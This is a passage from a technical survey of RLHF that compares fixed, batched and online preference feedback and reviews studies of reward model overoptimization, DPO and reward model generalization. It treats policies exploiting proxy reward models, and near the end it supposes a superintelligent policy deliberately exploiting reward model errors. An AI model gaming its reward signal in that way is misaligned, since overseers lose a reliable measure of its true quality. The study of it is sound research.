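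The team still recommended batches, for reasons beyond bugs and careless labellers. With batches, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains against it, so a developer can repair one component at a time. The developer can also plan a whole batch at once, choosing the outputs whose labels would be most informative. The team also cited earlier work on dialogue in which batched and continuous feedback had performed about equally well in simulation.

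### Fresh outputs without fresh judgements

Feedback on a policy's current outputs includes both new outputs and new human judgements of them. In most recent experiments, only the outputs are new, and a reward model fitted to old comparisons scores them.

Tang, Guo and colleagues ran the most thorough of these experiments in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human labellers to relabel four existing datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. On each relabelled dataset, they trained "offline" and "online" policies with the same loss, IPO, which is closely related to DPO. The offline policies learned directly from the comparisons. For the online policies, the researchers first fitted a smaller preference model to the same comparisons, then used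 it to judge new outputs as the policy trained.

Sampling helped in the experiments by Tang and colleagues even though the simulated human made no new judgements, as in those by Swamy and colleagues. At a given KL divergence from the starting policy, the online policies generally won more comparisons than the offline ones, and their best performance was higher on all four datasets. The lead was larger on summaries and helpfulness than on the other two. Tang and colleagues tuned learning rates, penalties and training lengths only for the offline policies, so the comparison, if anything, favoured those policies.

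They went on to test five explanations:

- Coverage. They saved every output and label from an online run, shuffled them, and trained offline policies on the result. These policies learned from the same data in a different order, yet except on the chat dataset they did little better than before. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling did.
- Quality of the outputs. They built a new dataset from the best online policies' outputs, with labels from the simulated human. Offline training on it barely improved on the starting policy.
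- Accuracy as a judge. A separate preference model predicted comparisons more accurately than an offline policy of the same size. But among the offline policies, the more accurate judges didn't write better outputs.
- The loss function. They replaced IPO with plain imitation of the preferred output in each pair. The gap closed on the chat dataset and remained on others. With this loss, however, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training.
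- Size. Policies with up to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap, but slowly.

The second test is the most direct test of whether new labels help. Its new labels came from the judge that defined success and covered excellent outputs, but they hardly helped, probably because the starting policy would seldom have written anything like those outputs. Offline training went better when at least one output in each pair came from the starting policy. So for methods like DPO and IPO, a comparison seems to be useful mainly when it includes an output the policy might currently write. The shuffling test fits this, because shuffling separates each comparison from the stage of training at which it was relevant. Coverage in the theorists' sense ignores order, so it can't be the full explanation.

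Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, think more of iterative training's advantage comes from the separate preference model. They too used a large reward model as the labeller. They compared ordinary DPO with three rounds of "iterative" DPO, in which a preference model fitted to the original comparisons picked the best and worst of the policy's new outputs. DPO had a win rate of 63.3% and the iterative version 72.7%, averaged over comparisons with the starting model and with the dataset's preferred answers.

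Zhang and colleagues then tried to get the same benefit without generating new outputs. A label in a dataset records only which answer won, not how clearly it won. They therefore had the preference model estimate the probability of each win, and trained the policy on these estimates as well as on the original labels. This method, DP3O, reached 68.0% and took 1.55 hours, against 2.67 for the iterative version. They call the two comparable, which is generous, but DP3O did get about half of the apparent advantage of fresh outputs from a fixed set of comparisons.

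### Fresh judgements

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, collected new judgements from an AI during training. At each step, the model being trained, the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, wrote two answers to each of 128 prompts. The large version of PaLM 2 chose between them, and the team used DPO to update the smaller model on those choices. As a baseline, they ran ordinary DPO on existing datasets of human comparisons.

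Human raters then compared the best policy of each kind. On Reddit summaries, they preferred the policy trained with ongoing AI feedback 64% of the time and the one trained on fixed data 8% of the time, and called the rest ties. The figures were 59% and 20% for helpfulness, and 60% and 4% for harmlessness. The raters also scored the summaries from 1 to 5, averaging 3.95 for ongoing feedback and 3.46 for fixed data. In one run on summaries, the fixed-data policy got sharply worse after about 3,500 steps, while the policy with ongoing feedback kept improving. Ongoing feedback also made answers longer, which raters tend to like, but its summaries still scored higher than others of the same length.

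These differences are large, but the labels differed in more than freshness. The fixed labels came from people, while the fresh ones came from a large language model and were far more numerous, since 2,000 steps use 256,000 comparisons. Most of the advantage depended on the quality of the labeller. When Guo and colleagues replaced the large labeller with a model the same size as the policy, the average score for summaries fell to 3.41, slightly below the 3.46 from fixed human data.

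A less prominent result in the same paper is better evidence. The team used a reward model trained on the large PaLM 2's judgements of outputs collected in advance. They ran DPO on the policy's current outputs twice, once with this frozen reward model choosing the winners and once with the large PaLM 2 choosing them directly. The policy, the training method and the original source of the judgements were the same. With Gemini Pro as the judge, the version trained with the frozen reward model won less than 30% of comparisons with the other version. Some of that loss is probably ordinary imprecision, because a reward model imitates its labeller imperfectly even on familiar outputs. The rest is what one would expect if the reward model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the old data.

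*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of fixed, batched and ongoing feedback. The policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. In every condition, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the human labellers. With a fixed dataset, all comparisons were between outputs of the starting policy. With batched feedback, the team retrained the policy and the policy's own reward model after every 25,600 comparisons. With ongoing feedback, they adjusted both after every 64 comparisons.

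The paper's best ongoing method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a fixed dataset of 200,000. That method estimates where the reward model is uncertain and uses the estimate to decide which outputs to compare, so the tenfold saving comes partly from choosing more informative comparisons, not only from collecting them during training. The paper's headline figure, a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, is an extrapolation. It assumes that a fixed dataset would need a billion comparisons to match the ongoing method, and nobody has run that experiment.

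Ongoing feedback was not reliable by default either, as earlier versions of the method improved for a while and then collapsed. Going back to an earlier policy or training more slowly avoided the collapse but gave a weaker result. Asghari and colleagues solved the problem by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every output. Dropping the reward model and updating the policy directly from the fresh comparisons gave only some improvement over fixed data, so the large saving required both fresh judgements and a reward model to generalise from them. Because the simulated labeller also decided which policy had won, the experiment measures only how fast a policy learns the labeller's preferences.

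### What predicts the difference

The distance a policy moves from its starting point is, by itself, a poor guide to whether fixed data will be enough. Ziegler and colleagues let their descriptive policy move 6 nats and their cheerful one 10, and fixed data was enough for both. The policy in the three-answer example moved no further, but it ended up producing answers that its data barely covered. Fixed data seems to be enough when the reward model's scoring rule still holds for the text the policy ends up producing. Cheerfulness is easy to learn from a few thousand examples, and a reward model that can detect it in ordinary stories can probably detect it in unusually cheerful ones. But whether a summary is accurate depends on the source text, and a rule learned from one policy's mistakes may miss another's.

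Difficulty in this sense has little to do with how hard the task is to perform. Pong is a game with simple rules and scoring, and frozen feedback failed there because the early clips showed only half of what the score rewards. A hard task might need few comparisons if those few are enough to show what counts as good. Before relying on a fixed dataset, a developer could test whether it is sufficient by asking people to judge a small sample of the trained policy's outputs and checking how often the reward model agrees with them.

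The policy seems to need fresh material less often than one might fear. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compares DPO on outputs from the current policy with a "semi-online" version, in which the model that generates the outputs is only periodically updated to match the one in training. Both clearly beat offline DPO, and the semi-online version came close to the fully online one. Some of the tasks had answers that a program can check, so the benefit of recent outputs is not limited to matters of taste. Together with the finding that light shuffling does no harm, this supports the use of batches.

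Studies disagree more about the effect of where the outputs come from. *CroCo* (2026) reports that training a 9-billion-parameter model on its own outputs beat the baseline in 10 of 14 settings. Using another model's outputs, with everything else unchanged, gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. The paper attributes the difference to the origin of the outputs, not their quality.

But *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) finds an exception. Its experiments trained each model in two rounds, using either the model's own outputs or outside ones in each round, and tested all four combinations. The results suggested that outside outputs work better early in training and the model's own work better later. When labellers compare a model's own outputs, they see only what it is able to write, a limit that the survey *Large Language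 Model Post-Training* (2026) also points out. A weak model may therefore learn more from an old dataset of better answers than from fresh comparisons of its own poor ones. The game experiments used expert recordings for much the same reason.

Label quality affects these results. Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison after reversing a random 30% or 45% of the labels. Reversing 50% would leave the labels with no information. The figures are again average win rates.

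| Labels reversed | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

With the worst labels, the previously best method performed by far the worst, and its win rate fell with each extra round. Its final policy beat the untrained starting model only 17% of the time. The preference model had learned little that was accurate, but the method still selected its highest- and lowest-scoring outputs and trained on them as if the ranking were certain. DPO on the same labels stayed close to where it started.

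This result concerns a frozen judge and random errors. Enough fresh labels would average out such errors, but not the game contractors' shared preference for fruitless exploration. Fresh judgements from a sound judge therefore matter most on tasks where old comparisons don't settle the scoring rule. More training on an unsound judge's verdicts makes the policy worse, whether those verdicts are old or new.

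Hardly any of these experiments used a judge weaker than the policy. The synthetic labellers used the true score, and the models simulating humans were mostly larger than the models they judged. Guo and colleagues tested one exception, in which the smallest PaLM 2 labelled the outputs of a larger policy. Its feedback made the policy more helpful than it had been at the start, but less helpful than feedback from the large PaLM 2 did. The judge was only one size smaller than the policy and only had to choose between two answers.

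## Experiments in which a large model plays the human labeller

A comparison of fixed and ongoing feedback covers only one dataset and one length of training, so it doesn't show how much training a set of comparisons can support before the policy starts to get worse. Finding that point requires measuring the true quality of outputs at many stages of training and for many reward models, and paying people to judge them all would cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human labellers.

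### A simulation with a known true score

This stand-in, the gold model, has 6 billion parameters, and its score counts as the true score by definition. The team sampled 100,000 pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions and recorded the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as the winner. They held back 10,000 of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy against one proxy at a time, while the gold model scored the policy's outputs without influencing the training.

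One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge" from ten answers, but from a hundred it picked an answer about a tornado full of debris. The proxy scored the tornado at 0.90 and the sponge at 0.23, while the gold model scored them at −0.34 and 0.48. The larger set of answers was more likely to include one that the proxy badly overrated.

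Scores on single questions are erratic, but the average over many questions follows a smooth curve. As training goes on, the proxy score keeps rising, while the gold score rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

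$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

where $R$ is the gain over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and its data. Take the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$. The true score peaks at 1.36 when $d = 2.72$ and is back to zero at $d = 7.39$. In nats, the peak comes at about 7.4 and the return to zero at about 55. Any further training leaves the policy worse than it was before RLHF, even if its proxy score is the highest yet.

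The peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and its height is $b$ times that distance, so a modest improvement in the reward model can matter a lot. With $a = 1$, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d = 2.72$ to $d = 4.48$ and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

Best-of-n sampling follows a slightly different formula, $R(d) = d\,(a - bd)$. The team chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, before running the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats, and the new data fitted it. The team didn't test the formula for reinforcement learning as strictly, and that formula can't hold very close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite.

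Random noise in the proxy can explain why the true score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why the true score later falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. If outputs are selected for high proxy scores, the true score rises on average by half as much as the proxy score, because the other half of the gain is noise. More selection would never make the outputs worse on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the dataset. In their interpretation, noise lowers $a$, while these unfamiliar outputs are mainly responsible for $b$.

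### Slow returns from more comparisons

The proxies learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on held-out comparisons. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.686, and going over the same 2,000 four times reduced it to 0.684. Training on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data helped proxies of every size, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how much.

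Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different answers, so the most a policy can learn from it is which of those answers is best. If the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $m$ independent answers is on average about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ better than a typical one. From this reasoning they prove that the gain in true score is at most

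$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows and $p$ is the share of all answers that would suit a given prompt. With $p = 1$, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 5.4. A thousand times as much data raises the ceiling by 38%.

The formula also suggests letting the policy move roughly $\ln(pM)$ nats, which is about 7 nats for a thousand comparisons and 14 for a million, again with $p = 1$. Stopping earlier wastes some of the data, and going further risks overoptimization.

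To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest proxies and error-free labels, the proposed curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true score, compared with 99.0% for a curve in $\ln M$ and 57% for a straight line in $M$. The exact shape is therefore uncertain, but returns clearly diminish fast. The same pattern held when a third of the labels were wrong.

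In these tests, the researchers selected or reweighted outputs sampled from the starting policy and did not train a policy. Their largest selection, the best of 8,192, has a KL divergence of only 8 nats from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves a policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n sampling does for the same gain, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

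For choosing between fixed and ongoing feedback, the proof's most important condition is that someone picks all the pairs in advance, without knowing their scores. Ongoing feedback breaks this condition, because earlier labels shape the policy that writes the next pairs. The ceiling therefore applies to a fixed dataset but not necessarily to ongoing feedback. The ceiling also makes the tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues measured less surprising, because returns from fixed data diminish so quickly that matching even a modest improvement would take a very large number of extra comparisons.

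### Larger models and more accurate judges

Larger proxies were harder to overoptimize. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could keep $a$ the same for every proxy, while $b$ fell steadily as the proxies grew. The size of the policy mattered less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak true score at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. If this held generally, a more capable AI would not exploit a reward model any faster than a weaker one. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two sizes are very little to extrapolate from.

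A newer study of creative writing had less encouraging results. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter gold model to label about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories. They trained smaller language models on these labels as judges that pick the better of two stories. "Answer-only" judges give just the verdict, while "thinking" judges write out their reasoning first. The researchers then froze the judges, had them choose winners among new stories from the policy, and trained the policy on those choices with DPO.

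With a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, the largest policy, at 8 billion parameters, reached its best gold rating first, around step 130. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the two smaller ones were still near their best when the runs ended at about step 460. With answer-only judges, larger policies did better. So a more capable policy can stop benefiting from a judge sooner, depending on the judge.

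The thinking judges were more accurate on held-out human stories at every size, yet they produced policies with lower peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. A thinking judge saved partway through its training, when it agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time, also trained a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that two reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, but the writing experiments are a reason not to rely on that. A developer who picks a reward model by its accuracy on old comparisons may pick one that becomes unreliable earlier on new outputs.

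Size was a better guide than accuracy to which judge worked best. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best answer-only judge was the largest, at 14 billion parameters. Size helped thinking judges less consistently, and the 8-billion-parameter one slightly beat the 14-billion-parameter one.

### What the KL penalty does

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, the usual safeguard against overoptimization. At a given distance from the starting policy, the penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early. The team warned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

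A penalty can also end a policy's improvement too soon. Raychev and colleagues varied $\beta$, the strength of the penalty that DPO assumes. The peak gold rating was 357 Elo points at their highest value, 0.1, and 1,122 at their lowest, 0.002. One would expect this if the penalty works like early stopping and these runs had not yet reached their peak.

A penalty of the right strength would hold the policy at its best point, but the developer can't find that point from the proxy score, which rises both before and after it. Even a developer who never retrains the reward model therefore needs some fresh judgements to know when to stop.

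### DPO overoptimizes too

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on a fixed set of Reddit summary comparisons, using DPO, IPO and a related method, SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset. For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. When $\beta$ allowed large moves, the policy often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data.

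The formula from the gold-model experiments fitted these win rates well, although a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. The fit usefully supports the simulations because here people made the comparisons and a different model was the judge.

Larger models overoptimized less in these experiments, which seems to conflict with the finding that policy size hardly matters. The likely reason is that in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. Accuracy was again a poor guide to quality. Among DPO-trained models of the same size, how accurately a model's implied scores ranked summaries had no clear relation to the quality of the summaries it wrote.

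Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to outputs that the data don't cover. The same lack of coverage allowed the unseen answer C to gain probability in the theory of DPO. They built a toy task with a single comparison between two sequences of actions, and all three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences that were not in the comparison.

### The predicted gain from repeated rounds

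If overoptimization comes from moving too far on one set of comparisons, batched feedback should delay it. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this would help. Suppose the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a newly trained reward model in each. One round covers $d/k$ and gains

$$\frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\ln\frac{d}{k}\right)$$

Adding up $k$ such rounds gives

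$$R = d\,(a - b\ln d + b\ln k)$$

so the advantage over a single round is $b\,d\ln k$. With the invented values from before, the predicted true scores are:

| Distance $d$ | One round | Two rounds | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.69 |
| 2.72 | 1.36 | 2.30 | 3.24 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 2.71 | 4.44 |
| 7.39 | 0 | 2.56 | 5.12 |
| 10 | −1.51 | 1.95 | 5.42 |

Fresh labels help most when the policy must move far from its starting point. At $d = 1$, four rounds of labelling raise the score by 0.69. At $d = 10$, they raise it by 6.93, turning a loss of 1.51 into a gain of 5.42. The benefit depends on $b$ because new comparisons correct errors about unfamiliar outputs, but they don't remove the loss from ordinary noise, which is part of $a$.

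The derivation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that distances add up from one round to the next. These assumptions imply that if each round stops at its own peak, it adds another 1.36 however many rounds came before, which is hard to believe. The formula also implies that dividing a fixed distance into ever shorter rounds increases the gain without limit. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down below some minimum distance, and they left both assumptions for others to test.

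### Four rounds in practice

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold model in place of the human labeller. In each round, the gold model labelled pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the proxy reward models 70 million and the policy 410 million. The researchers repeated nearly every version of the experiment with eight random seeds.

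In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its start. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. But the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in every version. Even where the average proxy and gold scores were close, the two sets of scores diverged again as the policy moved further.

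The best results came from training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. The fourth reward model had four times as much data as the first, which may explain part of the improvement. But a version that used only the newest comparisons, and so never trained a reward model on more data than the first one had, also avoided the collapse, though its scores were somewhat lower. Fresh comparisons therefore helped even when they replaced old ones. The experiment had no run with 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's outputs, so it doesn't show how much of the pooled version's success a larger fixed dataset could have matched. The first round may also be a weak baseline, since it had fewer comparisons than the 2,000 or so that Gao and colleagues' proxies needed to learn much.

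The formula for repeated rounds assumes that each round continues from where the last one stopped. Wolf and colleagues found that this was the worst way to start a round. The policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then its outputs had lost much of their variety, which limited what later training could improve. Starting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice, but then neither the distances nor the gains accumulate across rounds. Starting from a blend of the original and latest policies produced steady improvement but did not rescue the worst runs.

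Under the formula, rounds should be short enough to end before the policy learns to exploit the reward model. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round, so their result does not cleanly refute the formula. Asghari and colleagues report that batched feedback works better when batches are more frequent, as the formula predicts, although each extra batch requires more retraining. Still, the experiment by Wolf and colleagues suggests that new labels can correct a reward model more easily than they can repair a policy that has already learned to exploit it.

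### Combining and updating reward models without new labels

Researchers have also tried to get similar protection from the comparisons they already have. One approach, an ensemble, scores each output with several reward models and uses the average. A more cautious version uses the lowest score, as Barla and colleagues did with the probabilities from several policies. Wolf and colleagues built ensembles from the reward models of successive rounds. With 70-million-parameter models, neither averaging the scores nor merging the reward models into one by averaging their weights did better than using the newest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, ensembles had nearly matched the results of pooling all the data by the fourth round. Ensembles may therefore work better with larger models, but these ensembles still needed new labels in every round, and running several reward models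 takes more computing power.

Other recent methods let the reward model learn from the policy's new outputs without new labels. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the reward model estimates its own average score for each prompt. It treats outputs that score well above this average as good examples and those well below it as bad ones, and trains on the contrast. Its average accuracy on six tests of reward models rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. A policy trained with the improved model had a length-corrected win rate of 54.2% on the chatbot test AlpacaEval 2, up from 51.7%.

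*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, its internal activations as it processes an answer. After each training step, the reward model learns from the outputs it scored highest and lowest. On Reddit summaries, the policy's win rate was 75.3% with a frozen reward model and 81.6% with this method. The win rate fell to 66.9% when the reward model learned from its own scores without the hidden states, so the hidden states seem to carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%.

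These are real improvements, but the methods can't detect when a confident verdict is wrong. If the cook scores each new pot by the old rule and learns from those scores, the saltiest soup will always count as a good example. Self-training may extract more information from the original comparisons, much as sampling did for Swamy and colleagues, but it can't supply human judgements that are missing from them. Huang and colleagues plot rewards rising during training, but those rewards come from the reward models themselves, so the plots don't show whether overoptimization started later.

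A reward model is harder to exploit when it is repeatedly refitted against human examples. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a reward model that learns to tell a policy's answers from human-written ones. When the researchers froze the reward model, longer answers earned higher rewards, and the policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. Refitting the reward model to the policy's latest answers suppressed this, because answers much longer than the human ones became easy to recognise. The human examples stayed the same throughout, so fixed human data did close this loophole. But the method works by pulling the policy back toward what people wrote, which is of limited use for a system meant to do better than people.

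### Where the gold model differs from people

In all the gold-model experiments, the labeller's score counts as the true score, so the labeller is never wrong. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. The simulations probably overstate how useful fresh labels would be for outputs that people struggle to judge.

Gold models also score some answers oddly. The small proxy's top choice among 30,000 answers to the riddle was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it above the sponge. In the creative writing study, the policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge earned a high gold rating at its peak, although 94% of its stories opened with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also had a different, larger model compare the best stories produced under the two kinds of judge. It chose those from policies trained with answer-only judges in 42 of 80 cases,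 which is little better than chance. The gold model was an answer-only judge from the same model family, so its strong preference for those policies may partly reflect biases it shared with their judges.

The formulas were also fitted to results from policies that found the proxy's errors by trial and error. Gao and colleagues did not consider their models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, and they advise caution about extrapolating to systems that are. A superintelligent policy might work out where the reward model is wrong and exploit those errors directly. Its true score could then start to fall at a much smaller distance than the formulas predict.

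## Tests of reward models on material unlike their training data

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, so it encodes some information about what makes an answer accurate, polite or dangerous before it is trained on any comparisons. Perhaps the comparisons only need to show which of these qualities people want. If so, a good fixed dataset could be enough to train the model to score outputs that nobody has labelled. This is probably the best argument for collecting comparisons only once. Researchers can test it without training a policy, by training a reward model on one set of comparisons and counting how often it picks the preferred answer in another.

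### New questions and new answers

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of distribution shift separately in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. In a prompt shift, the questions change, so they trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. In a response shift, the questions stay the same but the answers come from a different model. The test answers came from two versions of Llama 3, one of which had been trained with iterative DPO. The response shift is closer to what happens during RLHF, where training changes the policy's answers but not the prompts.

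Lin and colleagues compared ordinary reward models with the implicit ones that DPO produces. On held-out comparisons from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the ordinary model doing better in 52% of runs. On comparisons from other datasets, the ordinary model was more accurate in 95% of runs. The implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at worst. It also did worse than the ordinary model when each kind of shift from the training data was tested separately.

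These models are now old and had only 2 to 7 billion parameters. But the result fits Swamy and colleagues' later explanation that sampling helps because a separate reward model can learn a simpler rule than a policy can. A fixed dataset therefore seems to be useful on a wider range of material when a developer uses it to train a separate reward model.

### From one dataset to another

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on each of six datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and tested each model on the other two datasets in its category. They mainly studied labels from a weak judge, but they also trained models on the original labels, and those results bear most directly on fixed datasets.

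One of these models, a Llama with 8 billion parameters, was trained on HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons in which the preferred answers are mostly long. It chose correctly in 79% of held-out HelpSteer3 comparisons but in only 61% of those from Anthropic Helpful, where the preferred answers are short. Guessing would get 50%. Part of this 18-point drop occurs because Anthropic Helpful is a harder test for any model. The same Llama reaches only 73% on it even when trained on Anthropic Helpful, so training on HelpSteer3 instead accounts for about 12 points of the drop.

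Measured this way, the drop in accuracy averages 5.2 points over all the pairings of datasets and models. In the full table of accuracies, the drop is about 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. A Llama trained on one dataset, RAIL, even got more of the harmlessness comparisons in PKU-SafeRLHF right (96%) than one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself (89%). A pretrained model may be able to learn to recognise harmful answers from almost any reasonable examples, as with cheerful ones in the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues.

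Some of the 5.2-point drop may come from differences in who labelled the datasets and by what standard, rather than from failure to generalise. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, one of the helpfulness sets, while people labelled HelpSteer3. A reward model that learned one standard perfectly would still lose points on the other wherever the two sets of labellers would disagree. But none of the test answers came from a policy trained against the reward model being tested. The drop could be much larger during actual training, which can push a policy toward answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

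Some of what a reward model learns from one dataset applies only to that dataset. The preferred answer is the longer one 59% of the time in Anthropic Helpful, but only 43% of the time in Anthropic Harmless, the companion set about safety. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, show how much such cues can raise a model's score. They trained ten models on HH-RLHF, the collection that contains both Anthropic sets, and none reached 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they also supplied each answer's length and toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the prompt, the best score rose to 0.84. That is a large gain from the same comparisons, but they measured it on HH-RLHF, and a cue like length could easily mislead the model on other data.

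Larger models lose somewhat less accuracy on unfamiliar data. Le and colleagues also trained small models, with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, on the original labels. Averaged in the same way, their accuracy fell by 6.6 points, compared with 5.2 for the models with 8 billion parameters. The small models were trained on only half of each training set, which may explain part of the difference. The larger model did worse in one case, when the Qwen models were trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful (58.4% for the large model and 59.4% for the small one).

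### Labels from a weaker judge

In their main experiment, Le and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. This setup stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. They split each dataset in half. A small teacher model learned from the original labels on the first half, then labelled the second half by giving each answer a probability of being the better one. A student model with 8 billion parameters learned only from the teacher's labels.

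This often worked on familiar data. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 reached 75.7% accuracy on held-out comparisons, against 74.0% for its teacher. But its accuracy fell to 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, barely better than guessing. Testing only on HelpSteer3 would not have revealed this drop.

Most of the problem, however, came from the change of dataset rather than the weak labels. On unfamiliar datasets, the students' accuracy was on average 6.4 points below that of large models trained directly on the target dataset with its original labels. Training on original labels from a different dataset accounted for 5.2 of those points, and the teacher's mistakes added only 1.2. The teacher had learned from the same labels that the researchers used as the correct answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about mistakes that human labellers share.

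Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset was overwriting general features that the pretrained model had started with. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalises the student for moving away from it internally:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on the teacher's labels} + \lambda D$$

Here $D$ is the average squared difference between the student's and the copy's last-layer activations on the two answers. The best value of $\lambda$ was 0.0001, the smallest tested, and stronger penalties kept the student from learning the task. Training took about 14% longer.

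With ANCHOR, the HelpSteer3 student scored 77.6% on familiar data and 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful, about the same as the model trained on the original HelpSteer3 labels. The average shortfall on unfamiliar data across all tests dropped from 6.4 points to 5.5. So the method removed nearly all of the loss due to weak labels and almost none of the loss due to unfamiliar material. It failed outright in one case, where a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its teacher's 59.4%. Keeping the pretrained features can prevent a reward model from losing something useful, but it adds no information about what a different group of labellers wants.

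### More comparisons, or different ones

Public preference datasets vary widely in size. HelpSteer3 has about 18,000 training comparisons as Le and colleagues used it, UltraFeedback has 54,000, and Anthropic Helpful has 115,000. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a larger one, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which has 385,000. SHP's creators inferred the preferences from Reddit votes instead of asking people to compare comments. They counted one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later but still scored higher.

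A dataset's size is a poor guide to how well training on it carries over to other data. Anthropic Helpful is more than six times as large as HelpSteer3, but when Le and colleagues tested Llama models on UltraFeedback, the one trained on HelpSteer3 did better, scoring 73.5% to 71.5%. With Qwen, the model trained on Anthropic Helpful did better, scoring 75.2% to 71.9%.

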